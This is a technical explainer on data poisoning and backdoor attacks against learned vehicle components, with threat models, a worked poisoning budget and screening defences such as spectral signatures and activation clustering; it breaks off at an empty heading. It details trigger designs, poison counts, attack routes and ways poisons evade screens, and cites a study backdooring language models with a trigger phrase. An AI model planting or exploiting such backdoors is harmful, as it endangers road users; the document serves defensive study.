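# Training vehicle machine-learning models to resist data poisoning and monitoring them at runtime

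## Learned components in vehicles, poisoned data and runtime monitors

Modern cars use machine-learning models to recognise traffic signs, detect obstacles and, in some designs, help with steering. Engineers fit such a model to examples, often many thousands of camera images labelled with the right answer, instead of writing its behaviour as rules. The resulting software is called a learned component. Its behaviour depends on the examples, so anyone who can change them can change what it does. Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion, deletion or alteration of training data for this purpose.

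Two safeguards address this risk. Some training methods limit how much a poisoned example can affect the component. A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks the component's inputs, internal values or outputs while the vehicle drives and raises an alarm when the component stops behaving as intended.

### From camera frame to brake command

Suppose a car's forward camera records a frame with a stop sign as the car approaches a junction. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) traces such a frame from sensing through data processing and perception to a structured output for the planning software.

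The frame arrives with data from the vehicle's other sensors, which vary considerably between makers. Gupta and Passerone count 13 cameras, 4 lidar units (which measure distance with laser light) and 6 radars on Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi, and 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar on a recent Tesla. Data processing filters and calibrates the frame, aligns it in time with the other measurements and, in many designs, fuses it with them. Much of this is conventional signal processing, but some fusion designs also use learned components.

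Perception is mostly learned. Neural networks detect and classify the objects in each frame, track them between frames, and output a list of objects with positions, velocities and class labels, such as "stop sign, 40 metres ahead". Prediction then estimates what other road users will do next, often with another learned component. Planning chooses a short trajectory, a sequence of waypoints that in this case ends at the stop line, and control converts it into throttle, steering and brake commands. Written rules and classical feedback controllers used to handle planning and control. According to Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, neural networks now frequently supplement or replace the classical controllers too.

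Some designs skip the object list. End-to-end models such as DAVE-2 and PilotNet map camera images to driving actions with no rule-based step in between. Newer systems, such as DriveVLM, CarLLaVA and VLM-AD, use vision-language models, which process images and text together, to bring the context of a scene into planning. A modular system produces an intermediate result that a second function can check, for example by looking up a detected stop sign on a map, whereas a pure end-to-end network outputs only the driving command. The end-to-end network is trained on recordings of driving, in which each image is labelled with a steering angle or a speed.

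In both designs, an error early in the chain affects braking. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues stress that perception feeds planning and control with little human oversight. If the network misreads a stop sign as a speed limit, the car drives into the junction without stopping.

### How a sign recogniser learns

The running example is a traffic-sign recogniser, which is small enough to reason about numerically. It takes a small image cropped to a single sign and assigns it to one of 43 classes. Its training set has about 1,000 images per class, or about 43,000 in all.

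These figures are a rounded version of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public dataset described in *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012). The real dataset has 51,840 images, 12,630 of them in the test set, which leaves an average of about 910 training images per class. Its classes vary more in size, and speed-limit signs make up a third of all images. The images come from roughly ten hours of daytime video on German roads, with 30 images of each physical sign taken as the car drove past. A thousand images of one class therefore show only about 33 different signs. The best entry in the 2011 competition, a committee of neural networks, classified 99.46% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.84% for the average human participant.

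The training set consists of pairs: an image $x_i$ and its label $z_i$, the class that the image is supposed to show. The network is a function $F_\Theta$ with a large number of adjustable values $\Theta$, mainly its weights. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the network's output for an image lies from the label. Training searches for the values that make the total loss small:

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

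Here $S$ is the number of training examples. No practical method solves this exactly, so the training program approaches a solution in many gradient steps. In each step it takes a small batch of examples, computes whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The program does the same arithmetic on poisoned examples as on clean ones, which lets an attacker influence the weights through the training data.

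Each layer of the network multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its own weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. The resulting numbers, called the layer's activations, form the network's internal description of the image, and several defences and monitors work by reading them.

### Poisoned examples, backdoors and the clean test set

Poisoning attacks differ in their goals. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the term availability poisoning for attacks that degrade the model on all inputs, and targeted poisoning for attacks that change its answer on a few chosen inputs. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker teaches the model a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a yellow square on a stop sign. A trigger can be a pattern, an object or a situation.

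Attackers also differ in whether they can change the labels. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker gives the altered examples false labels, for example by pasting the yellow square onto images of stop signs and labeling them "speed limit". The Institut für Neuroinformatik, which publishes the German benchmark, stores the training labels in plain text files with one class number per image, so someone with write access can relabel an image by changing only that number.

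In clean-label poisoning, the labels remain correct. The attacker might add the square to genuine speed-limit signs, so that the network learns to associate it with that class, and later put a square on a stop sign to make the network misclassify it. NIST notes that such attacks typically need more poisoned examples but rest on a more realistic assumption, since attackers often can't control the labelling. For example, a carmaker might collect images from many sources but have its own staff label them.

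Three quantities describe how large an attack is and how well it works. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker controls. Gupta and Passerone write the poisoned set as $D' = D \cup \Delta$, where $D$ is the original data and $\Delta$ is a set of manipulated examples whose size may not exceed a budget. The poisoning rate is then $|\Delta| / |D'|$. At a rate of 1%, the attacker controls about 430 of the sign recogniser's training images. A single doctored sign on the recording route would supply 30 images, which is 0.07% of the whole set but 3% of its class. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

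Ordinary validation measures only clean accuracy. The team tests the model on images that were not used in training and accepts it if it gets enough of them right. This works against availability poisoning, which according to NIST usually causes a large drop in the standard metrics. It fails against a backdoor because none of the test images contains the trigger, and adding more images of the same sort would not help.

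*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoor poisoning and demonstrated it on a detector for US road signs. The attacker controlled the whole training run but planted the backdoor through the training data, by adding copies of sign images with a small yellow square and a false label. The backdoored detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data, and classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

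The attack was slightly easier to detect than the average accuracy suggests. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell from 88.3% to 82.9% when the trigger was the yellow square, and to 76.3% when it was a picture of a bomb. A tester who compared accuracy class by class could have noticed the drop, but would have needed an unpoisoned model for comparison, and a drop of a few points in one class can have many causes other than poisoning.

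A backdoor can also go undetected even when the test set contains the trigger. If the attacker poisoned the images before the team split them into training and test sets, some triggered images end up in the test set with their false labels, and the evaluation counts the model's wrong answers on them as correct.

### What "out of specification" can mean

Learned perception is difficult to monitor at runtime because it lacks a well-defined specification. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists this first among the problems that learned perception brings. A monitor for a conventional function compares behaviour with a written requirement, for instance that the distance to the nearest obstacle must exceed the braking distance. A requirement for a sign recogniser can state that it shall output "stop" whenever the image shows a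 stop sign, but nobody can define in terms of pixels which images those are, which is why the carmaker needs a learned component.

Testing cannot fill the gap either, because it covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The winning networks in the German competition took colour images of 48 by 48 pixels, or 6,912 numbers per image, and the benchmark tests them on 12,630 images. A network's own confidence is also a poor guide, because it can be high when the network is wrong, as the Post-it note showed.

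Engineers therefore have to define "out of specification" in terms that a monitor can compute. One option is to use the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which they designed the system. Another is to use the training data and treat an input as out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike that data. An input can meet one definition and not the other. The German benchmark contains no night-time images, so a sign lit by headlights is OOD for a recogniser trained only on that benchmark. Whether it is also outside the ODD depends on whether the manufacturer promises that the system works at night.

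Neither test can establish whether the model's output is correct. Ferreira and colleagues point out that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. In the German competition, a single right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the winning committee's errors. It was an ordinary German sign, in daylight, from a class in the training set, but overexposure had washed out the yellow centre in about half of its images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a third kind of monitor to the ODD and OOD kinds. This monitor uses the model's internal values or outputs to detect out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs, which are those that this particular model gets wrong.

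A backdoor doesn't fit these definitions well. The model's output is wrong, but the input, such as a stop sign with a yellow square on a dry road at noon, is inside any reasonable ODD. The input may even resemble the training data, since the attacker put such squares there.

### The order of the work

The team applies safeguards at each stage of the component's life. Before training, it works out who could have tampered with the data, controls the sources and screens the examples. It then chooses a training method that limits the influence of any poisoned examples that remain, and inspects the trained model for signs of a backdoor. Before release, it designs the runtime monitor, decides what the vehicle does when the monitor raises an alarm, and tests the model and monitor together. In operation, the monitor runs alongside the component on every frame.

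The data come first because every later step uses them. Engineers usually set a monitor's alarm threshold with images from the collection used to train the model, so poisoned data can compromise both the model and the monitor meant to check it.

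## Working out who could poison the data and what it would do

A poisoning threat model is a short document that lists who could tamper with the training data, what they could change and how the vehicle would then behave. It should also state the poisoning budget, the largest number of poisoned examples that the later safeguards have to withstand.

Gupta and Passerone build their threat model by listing the vision system's assets and weaknesses, then sorting known attacks by whether they enter through the data, the model or the live input. Poisoning enters through the data or through an already poisoned model. Attacks on the live input need no access to training. In one experiment Gupta and Passerone describe, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier read it as 80 km/h. An attacker who wants a single misreading therefore has easier options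 than poisoning, which makes more sense for someone who wants the same hidden fault in every car that runs the model.

For each route into the data, the team writes down what an attacker could change, how many examples they could reach and who would notice. It should also record what it assumes the attacker knows, since published attacks differ widely in this assumption.

### Routes into the training data

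An attacker can put an object beside the road where data-collection cars will record it. *MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026) assumes an attacker who can do only this and has no access to the labels, the model or the training run. The number of poisoned examples depends on how many objects the attacker places and how often the cars pass. In the German sign benchmark, one pass of one sign gives 30 images. A labeller may see the object but will still label the sign correctly, so has no error to report.

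**Fleet uploads.** Carmakers also collect recordings from test fleets and customers' cars. *BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues) describes an attacker who compromises the data loggers in test vehicles and adds small errors to their measurements. The attacker can alter only what those vehicles upload. For a steering network, the logger records both the camera image and the steering angle that serves as its label, so the attacker can falsify both. The team that receives the uploads could notice the tampering by comparing data from vehicles that drove the same roads.

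A contract annotator can usually change labels but not images, and only in their own share of the work. A second annotator who labels the same images independently would catch most false labels, but many teams recheck only a sample. This exposes an annotator who falsifies hundreds of labels but may miss one who falsifies a few dozen.

Someone who contributes to a public dataset, or controls the server that distributes it, can change images and labels together, potentially throughout the dataset. The carmaker can use a checksum to confirm that its copy matches the published one, but this gives no protection if the published copy was already poisoned.

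**Web-scraped pretraining data.** Many vision models start from a network that another organisation trained on images and captions from the web. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get examples into that data. An attacker's examples will be a tiny share of the total, but there could plausibly be hundreds of them, and the carmaker's staff will probably never look at any.

An attacker who supplies downloaded model weights can train the network in any way they like. The poisoning rate is then meaningless to the carmaker. The carmaker could expose the backdoor only by inspecting the model itself, because screening its own images would reveal nothing.

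**Fine-tuning data.** Teams often adapt a pretrained model with a small dataset, so a few poisoned examples make up a large share of it. The 30 images of one doctored sign would be 1.5% of a fine-tuning set of 2,000. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) assumes an attacker who slips altered video clips into the fine-tuning data.

### What poisoning has done to driving models

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, attacked four lane detectors with a method called DBALD. They edited a trigger, either a patch of mud or a traffic cone, into road images and changed the lane labels to match the fault they wanted. When the trigger appeared later, the detectors output lanes that were shifted sideways, rotated or missing. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the attack's average success rate on CULane, a dataset of mostly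 complex urban scenes, ranged from 66.5% to 76.4% depending on the detector.

The attack lost surprisingly little strength at lower poisoning rates. With 1% of the images poisoned, the lane-shifting attack still succeeded 64% of the time on one detector and 68% on another. The first detector scored 75.3% on clean images, compared with 75.0% for its unpoisoned version, so testing on clean images would not have revealed the poisoning. Liao and colleagues give 1% as 177 images, which implies a training set of about 17,700. The full CULane training set has about 88,000 images, of which 177 would be 0.2%.

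In further tests with real objects, the backdoor succeeded 57% of the time in 100 images of cones on closed roads, taken by day and by night, and 62% of the time in 50 images of mud. These tests measured the detector's output on images, not the path a car using the detector would take.

Parsons and Li poisoned PointPillars, which detects cars, pedestrians and cyclists in LiDAR data. They added a dense cluster of points to one car in each of 16 training frames, out of 3,260, and left every label correct. When they added the cluster to pedestrians and cyclists in testing, the detector reported a car in their place 73% of the time. In a control run that used a cluster of randomly placed points for both poisoning and testing, it did so 42% of the time.

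These results are hard to interpret, partly because the control detector was poisoned too. Comparing the two detectors therefore doesn't separate the effect of poisoning from that of covering a pedestrian with a thousand extra points. In both runs, the original pedestrian or cyclist went undetected in at least 99% of cases. The success rate also includes cars that the detector reported with a confidence as low as 0.1. Detection performance on clean data was 6.1 points lower than the published model's, a drop that a team comparing versions would probably investigate. Parsons and Li attribute the drop to the brief retraining, but they don't report results from a detector retrained on clean data, which would confirm this. They ran all their tests digitally.

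Shuai and colleagues attacked a video world model, which predicts the next frames of a driving scene and passes its internal description of that future to a planning module. They added an oncoming delivery rider in yellow to the first four frames of each poisoned clip and left the next four as recorded, so the model learned that this rider disappears. The clips contain no false label for a reviewer to find. The researchers trained the planner only on clean data. With 5% of the clips poisoned, the model left the rider out of its prediction and the planner drove on in 86.2% of triggered tests, compared with 12.5% for a model fine-tuned on clean clips.

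That experiment was digital, and no vehicle drove the planned path. Its size is unclear because the researchers list 14 validation clips with the trigger for the 2.5% setting and 28 for the 5% setting, but the success rates they report don't match a whole number of clips out of either total. The backdoor was also imprecise, since a yellow bicycle set off the full failure 31.4% of the time. Such accidental activations could expose a backdoor during ordinary testing if similar objects are common enough on the road.

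Burbano and colleagues show that data poisoning can also affect learned components that aren't neural networks. They attacked two standard types of feedback controller, which have only a few parameters and which engineers often fit to recorded driving data. By slightly altering about 10% of the recorded values, they made the car overreact to disturbances at one frequency. In one lane-keeping controller, the largest amplification of any disturbance rose from a factor of 1 (0 decibels) to about 2.5 (7.96 decibels).

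In simulation, a car ahead could then cause a crash by speeding up and braking in a rhythm. The poisoned cruise controllers crashed in every run when the lead car's peak acceleration was between 3.5 and 5 m/s². With gentler manoeuvres, the crash rate was 33% for one type of controller and 78% for the other. The unpoisoned controllers never crashed. The effect also occurred in small laboratory robots travelling at 1 m/s. A tool that searches for dangerous manoeuvres found only one crash in 60 runs against the poisoned controllers, so scenario testing could easily have missed the fault.

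Researchers have also planted backdoors in driving vision-language models. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports that a pedestrian holding a red balloon caused sudden acceleration in 92% of tests.

| Study | Task | Poisoned training data | Result with the trigger | Comparison | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Lane detection | 1% (177 images) to 15% | 64–77% for shifted lanes | Not reported | Digital; 57% with real cones, 62% with real mud |
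| Parsons and Li | LiDAR object detection | 0.5% (16 frames) | 73% | 42% with a random cluster | Digital |
| Shuai and colleagues | Video prediction and planning | 2.5% and 5% of clips | 70% and 86.2% | 12.5% with clean training | Digital, recorded video |
| Burbano and colleagues | Cruise control | About 10% of recorded values | 33–100% crashes | No crashes with clean training | Simulation and small robots |

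All of these targets were research systems, and none of the four studies in the table reports a poisoned model in a production vehicle. Gupta and Passerone mention fatal crashes in Florida and Arizona as examples of the limits of perception, not of poisoning. The lack of a reported case is only weak reassurance, because an investigator who saw a single misread sign would have little reason to suspect the training data.

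### Does the count or the rate matter?

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 430 of the sign recogniser's 43,000 images, and the team then doubles the dataset by adding clean images. The share of poisoned images falls from 1% to 0.5%, but the count stays at 430. The added images protect against the attack only if its success depends on the share rather than the count.

Adding clean images does little to undo the backdoor, even though it makes the poisoned images a smaller share of the examples summed in the training loss. A clean image without the trigger provides almost no information about how the network should respond to the trigger. The network also trains on all 430 poisoned images in each pass through the data, however many clean ones there are.

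The best evidence on how many poisoned samples an attacker needs comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) describes experiments by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text, and planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning.

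No experiment in the table above tests the same thing on driving data, which would require holding the number of poisoned examples fixed while the clean dataset grows. Liao and colleagues varied the poisoning rate on a dataset of fixed size, so the count and the rate rose together. Their results show that the attack saturates early, because raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 10% increased the success rate by only about nine or ten percentage points.

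Poisoning may affect driving models and language models differently. Driving models usually train on the same data many times, so each poisoned image has more influence than a document that a language model trains on once. But clean driving data may weaken the attack if it contains objects that resemble the trigger. Liao and colleagues found cone-like shapes in 129 clean images, each of which trains the detector to behave normally near a cone. Larger datasets contain more of these counterexamples, so the proportion of poisoned images may matter if the trigger is a common object, while their absolute number probably matters more if it is rare.

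The figure of 250 therefore doesn't transfer to a sign recogniser, which has a different task, kind of data and training process. A team still should not assume that collecting more clean data will make a fixed number of poisoned images harmless, and it should state the amount of poisoned data it assumes as a count as well as a rate.

### A poisoning budget for the sign recogniser

To set a budget, the team estimates how many examples an attacker could alter through each route before someone noticed. The figures here are assumptions for the running example, and a real team would use its own. Of the 43,000 images, 25,000 come from the carmaker's recording cars, 8,000 from 200 customers' cars and 10,000 from a public dataset. Ten contractors label the 33,000 images that the carmaker collected, and its staff recheck a random 10% of each contractor's work.

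The recheck limits how many labels a dishonest contractor can falsify without being noticed. Each contractor labels 3,300 images, and staff recheck 330 of them. If honest contractors mislabel 1% of images, staff will find about three errors in each sample. Fifty deliberate false labels would raise that to about eight, which might pass for carelessness. Falsifying 430 labels would raise it to about 46, too many to pass for carelessness.

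For the other two bounded attack routes, the team assumes that an attacker could doctor ten signs along the recording routes, at 30 images each, and compromise two customers' cars, which upload 40 images each. It adds the three figures because one attacker could use all three attack routes.

| Route | What the attacker can change | Assumed reach | Who would notice | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
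| Objects beside the road | Image content; labels stay correct | 10 signs × 30 images | Labellers, if they report repeated markings | 300 |
| Fleet uploads | Images and recorded measurements | 2 cars × 40 images | The receiving team, if it compares cars | 80 |
| Labelling contractor | Labels | 50 of 3,300 labels | Staff who recheck the sample | 50 |
| **Total for the main training set** | | | | **430 images (1%)** |
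| Later fine-tuning set of 2,000 images | Image content | 1 sign × 30 images | Labellers, if they report the marking | 30 images (1.5%), counted separately |
| Public dataset | Images and labels | Up to 10,000 images | The publisher or other users | No useful limit; control the source |
| Web-scraped pretraining data | Images and captions | Unknown, plausibly hundreds | Probably nobody at the carmaker | No useful limit; inspect the model |
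| Downloaded weights | The whole model | Not measurable in images | Someone who inspects the model | No useful limit; control the source and inspect the model |

The budget of 430 images is a small share of the dataset, but if the attacker aimed all of them at a single class, they would make up about 43% of its 1,000 images. The team should therefore test its defences against attacks concentrated in one class as well as attacks spread across the dataset. It should also test smaller attacks, since 16 LiDAR frames and 177 lane images were enough in the experiments above, and a defence that looks for large groups of similar examples could miss a small group.

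## Controlling and screening the data before training

The protections that take the least effort make tampering harder, or easier to undo once it is discovered, and don't require anyone to recognise a poisoned example. Statistical screens then search for the poisoned examples that got through.

### Controls that need no detection

The team should record which car and camera took each image, when and where it was taken, and who labelled it. If the team later learns that someone tampered with a customer's car, it can find and delete that car's images. It can also use these records to limit how many images any one car or contractor supplies to a class. The records don't help against stickers that an attacker puts on roadside signs, because those images come from trustworthy cars. They help little with scraped data, because the only origin the team can record is a web address.

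A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and altering even one bit of the file changes the hash. If the car computes an image's hash when it records the image and sends the hash to a separate store, the team can detect any later change to the image. Labels need their own hash once the labeller has finished. Hashing reveals tampering during storage and transfer, but not by an attacker who alters the scene or controls the car's data logger, because that attacker acts before the hash exists.

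Versioning saves each change to the dataset as a new version instead of overwriting the old one, with a list of the images added, removed or relabelled. The team records which version it used to train each model. If someone relabels many images at once, the change appears in the list and the team can return to the version before it. This does not remove poison that was already in the first version.

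Splitting the labelling work limits how many labels one contractor can corrupt. If a program randomly assigns the 33,000 images among the ten contractors, each can mislabel only the 77 or so stop signs they receive. Nobody who chooses images should also label them. Contractors who collude can bypass these controls, and so can anyone who controls the program.

Staff can also relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels. With the 10% sample assumed for the sign recogniser, 50 false labels from one contractor could pass for carelessness. With a 30% sample, those 50 labels would raise the number of errors found from about 10 to 25, which is much harder to attribute to carelessness, but staff would have to relabel 9,900 images instead of 3,300.

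Relabelling is good at finding false labels but poor at finding altered images with correct labels. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) gave 48 professional labellers poisoned sets of 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. The labellers caught about 92% of the unaltered images with false labels and 89% of the altered images with false labels. They missed more than 86% of the altered images with correct labels, which is close to guessing, and flagged 9% of the clean images. A yellow square on a large photograph of a sign would be easier to see, but a labeller could reasonably take it for an ordinary sticker.

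The last control is a small trusted set, which the team's own staff record and label twice, and which nobody who handles the main data can change. Many defences need a very clean trusted set. Zeng and colleagues tested a backdoor-removal method called I-BAU with 1,000 trusted images from the German sign benchmark. It cut the attack success rate from 97% to 13% when the set was clean, but the attack still succeeded 82% of the time when eight of the images were poisoned. The team shouldn't draw its trusted set from the main data, because at a poisoning rate of 1%, a random 1,000 images would include about ten poisoned ones.

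### Spectral signatures

Statistical screens rely on a poisoned image producing different activations from clean images with the same label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search for this difference one class at a time:

1. Train a first network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each of the $n$ images in a class, record the activations of a late layer as a list of numbers $r_i$, the image's features.
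3. Centre the features by subtracting their mean $\bar r$.
4. Find the direction $v$ along which the centred features vary most, known as the top singular vector.
5. Score each image by its squared projection on that direction, $\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$.
6. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisons, and train a new network on the rest.

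If the team assumes that 5% of a 1,000-image class is poisoned, it removes 75 images. It doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so it removes 75 from each of the 43 classes and loses 3,225 images, most of them clean.

The method works because a group of unusual images stretches the class in one direction. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the average features of the clean and poisoned images. The covariance matrix, which describes how the features of the whole class vary, is then

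$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

If $\Delta$ is large, the last term dominates and $v$ points roughly along $\Delta$, so the poisoned images get high scores. Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates nearly all the poisoned images from the clean ones if $\|\Delta\|^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. This condition requires the group averages to lie about 11$\sigma$ apart at 5% poison and about 24$\sigma$ apart at 1%. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but the formula shows why a smaller group of poisoned images has to differ more from the clean ones before the screen can find it.

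In the CIFAR-10 tests, each class had 5,000 clean images, and the researchers added 250 or 500 triggered images with false labels. After one round of removal, the retrained networks produced the attacker's intended label about as rarely as a network trained only on clean data. In the weakest case, where the trigger was a single grey pixel, the screen left 57 of the 250 poisoned images in the data, yet the attack success rate fell from 74% to 2%. The same calculation on raw pixels failed because ordinary variation between photographs hid the trigger.

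The screen also fails when an attacker makes the poisoned images' features resemble clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) applied the screen to classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and flagged the 135 with the highest scores. For most of the class pairs tested, the screen found no poisoned images, although a random choice of 135 would have included about 17.

Tying the number of removals to the assumed number of poisons can also discard many clean images. If all 430 images in the sign recogniser's poisoning budget were in one class, the rule would remove 645 of that class's 1,000 images, and the team would have to remove as many from every other class. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for models that many devices train jointly, still uses the projection on $v$ but flags only examples far above the average, so it does not remove a fixed number from clean classes.

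### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also start from a network trained on the suspect data. They take the activations of its last hidden layer for one class, compress them to ten numbers per image and divide the images into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. K-means always returns two groups, so the team has to decide whether one of them is poisoned.

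The quickest test is to compare the sizes of the two groups. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poison split 85 to 15. A large attack could defeat this test, since 430 poisoned images in a class of 1,000 would give a split of 57 to 43, like that of a clean class. A slower and more reliable test is to train a new network without one group and use it to classify that group. If the images are stop signs with false labels, the new network will mostly label them "stop". This test doesn't help against clean-label poisoning, because the new network will still label a genuine speed-limit sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign.

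The researchers tested the method on images of US road signs in five classes. The poisoned images showed stop signs with a Post-it-like square added, labelled as speed limit signs. The method separated poisoned from clean images perfectly when 15% or 33% of the images were poisoned. The researchers couldn't get the backdoor to work at 10% or less, so the results don't show whether the method detects smaller attacks. The method also worked on a class that mixed different warning signs, so variety within a class doesn't necessarily prevent detection.

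Later attacks are harder to catch. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), clean and poisoned features don't separate well when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested activation clustering against four clean-label backdoors, each with 10% of one class poisoned. It reduced one attack's success rate from 91% to 4% but left the other three at 89% to 94%, almost the same as with no defence.

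### Nearest-neighbour label checks

Some clean-label attacks need no trigger. The attacker chooses one image that the network will later classify, such as a photograph of a particular stop sign, and slightly alters speed-limit images until their features resemble those of the stop sign. A network trained on the altered images learns to classify that part of the feature space as "speed limit" and misclassifies the stop sign.

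*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) exploits the mismatch between features and label. For each training image, the method finds the $k$ images with the closest features and discards the image unless its label is the most common among them. The altered speed-limit images have features close to those of stop signs, so most of their neighbours are labelled as stop signs and the altered images are discarded. $k$ should be more than twice the number of poisoned images, so that they cannot form a majority of the neighbours. For a budget of 430 poisoned images, that means a $k$ of at least 861, close to the sign recogniser's class size of 1,000.

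With $k$ equal to the class size, the check removed 799 of 800 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and only 0.6% of the clean ones. But Peri and colleagues computed the features with a network they had trained only on clean data, and a carmaker may not have such data. In the tests by Han and colleagues, the check found only 19 to 219 of 500 poisoned images, depending on the attack. It will probably also miss a genuine speed-limit sign with a sticker on it, since most of the sign's neighbours will be other speed-limit signs with the same label.

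### Meta-Sift and SAGE

Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, selects a small set of images that are very likely to be clean, which can then serve as a trusted set. It assumes that a network trained on clean images will do badly on poisoned ones. It therefore looks for the subset $B$ of the data for which a network trained on $B$ has the largest total loss on everything else:

$$B^* = \arg\max_{B} \sum_{i \notin B} \mathcal{L}_i\big(\Theta^*(B)\big), \qquad \Theta^*(B) = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i \in B} \mathcal{L}_i(\Theta)$$

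$\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on image $i$. $B$ must contain an equal number of images from each class and at least half of the data, because the method assumes most images are clean.

No computer could try every subset, so a small second network gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 according to its loss, and training adjusts both networks together. The program repeats this with random variations, combines the weights and picks the highest-weighted images in each class. Zeng and colleagues report that it selected no poisoned images under a wide range of attacks. The method is much less useful for cleaning a whole dataset. When Han and colleagues used it to discard the 1,000 lowest-ranked images, they removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images.

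SAGE, which Han and colleagues designed, needs a few images that an expert has already confirmed as clean or poisoned. In the main CIFAR-10 tests there were 22: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A separate network, trained on a different dataset, turns every image into features. SAGE then estimates the probability that image $i$ is poisoned as a weighted average over the verified set $G$:

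$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

The value $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, and $s_{ij}$ measures how similar the two images' features are. The learned constant $\tau$ (not the spectral score here) controls how much the closest matches count. The program removes the image if the result is 0.5 or more.

Against attacks without a trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and removed at most 2% of the dataset, though 35% to 51% of the removed images were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images. It was weaker against clean-label backdoors, which still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time.

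The counts of poisoned images found are better evidence than some of the attack success rates in this study. In one test, the nearest-neighbour check removed 205 images (0.4% of the data), only 19 of them poisoned, but the attack success rate fell from 75% to 10% and clean accuracy from 94.9% to 89.7%. Removing so few images would hardly cause either drop, so the researchers may have trained the defended networks differently from the undefended ones.

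The same recipe would need 86 verified clean images and two verified poisons for the sign recogniser. The poisons are the difficult part, because a team that has none can't use SAGE. The method also assumes that the remaining poisons resemble the verified ones. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could vary the poisons to break this assumption, but they did not test such an attack.

### Augmentation can spread the poison

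Teams often enlarge a dataset with altered or synthetic copies, a practice called augmentation. In tests on 3D point clouds, *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of what some researchers have suggested, which is that augmentation also cleans the data because a generator mostly reproduces common, benign features.

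A classifier was trained to distinguish two kinds of object, with 1,500 training examples of each. Poisoning an example of the target class meant deleting half of its points at random and keeping the correct label. Without augmentation, the classifier trained directly on the poisoned data. With augmentation, a generative network learned from the poisoned target class and produced synthetic shapes that replaced the originals. The test set was not poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 40%, the attack added missed detections equal to 5.8% of all test samples without augmentation and 17.6% with it. Half of the 600 test samples belonged to the target class, so the miss rate for that class rose by about 12 percentage points without augmentation and 35 with it.

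The study is motivated by self-driving cars, but it used computer-designed shapes rather than LiDAR recordings. The attack lowered general accuracy and planted no backdoor. Lazrag and colleagues tested only one generator, so the result doesn't show that flipping or cropping images would have the same effect. Still, the team has good reason to screen the data before training a generator on it, and to record which examples each synthetic example came from.

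### Rare scenes that look like poison

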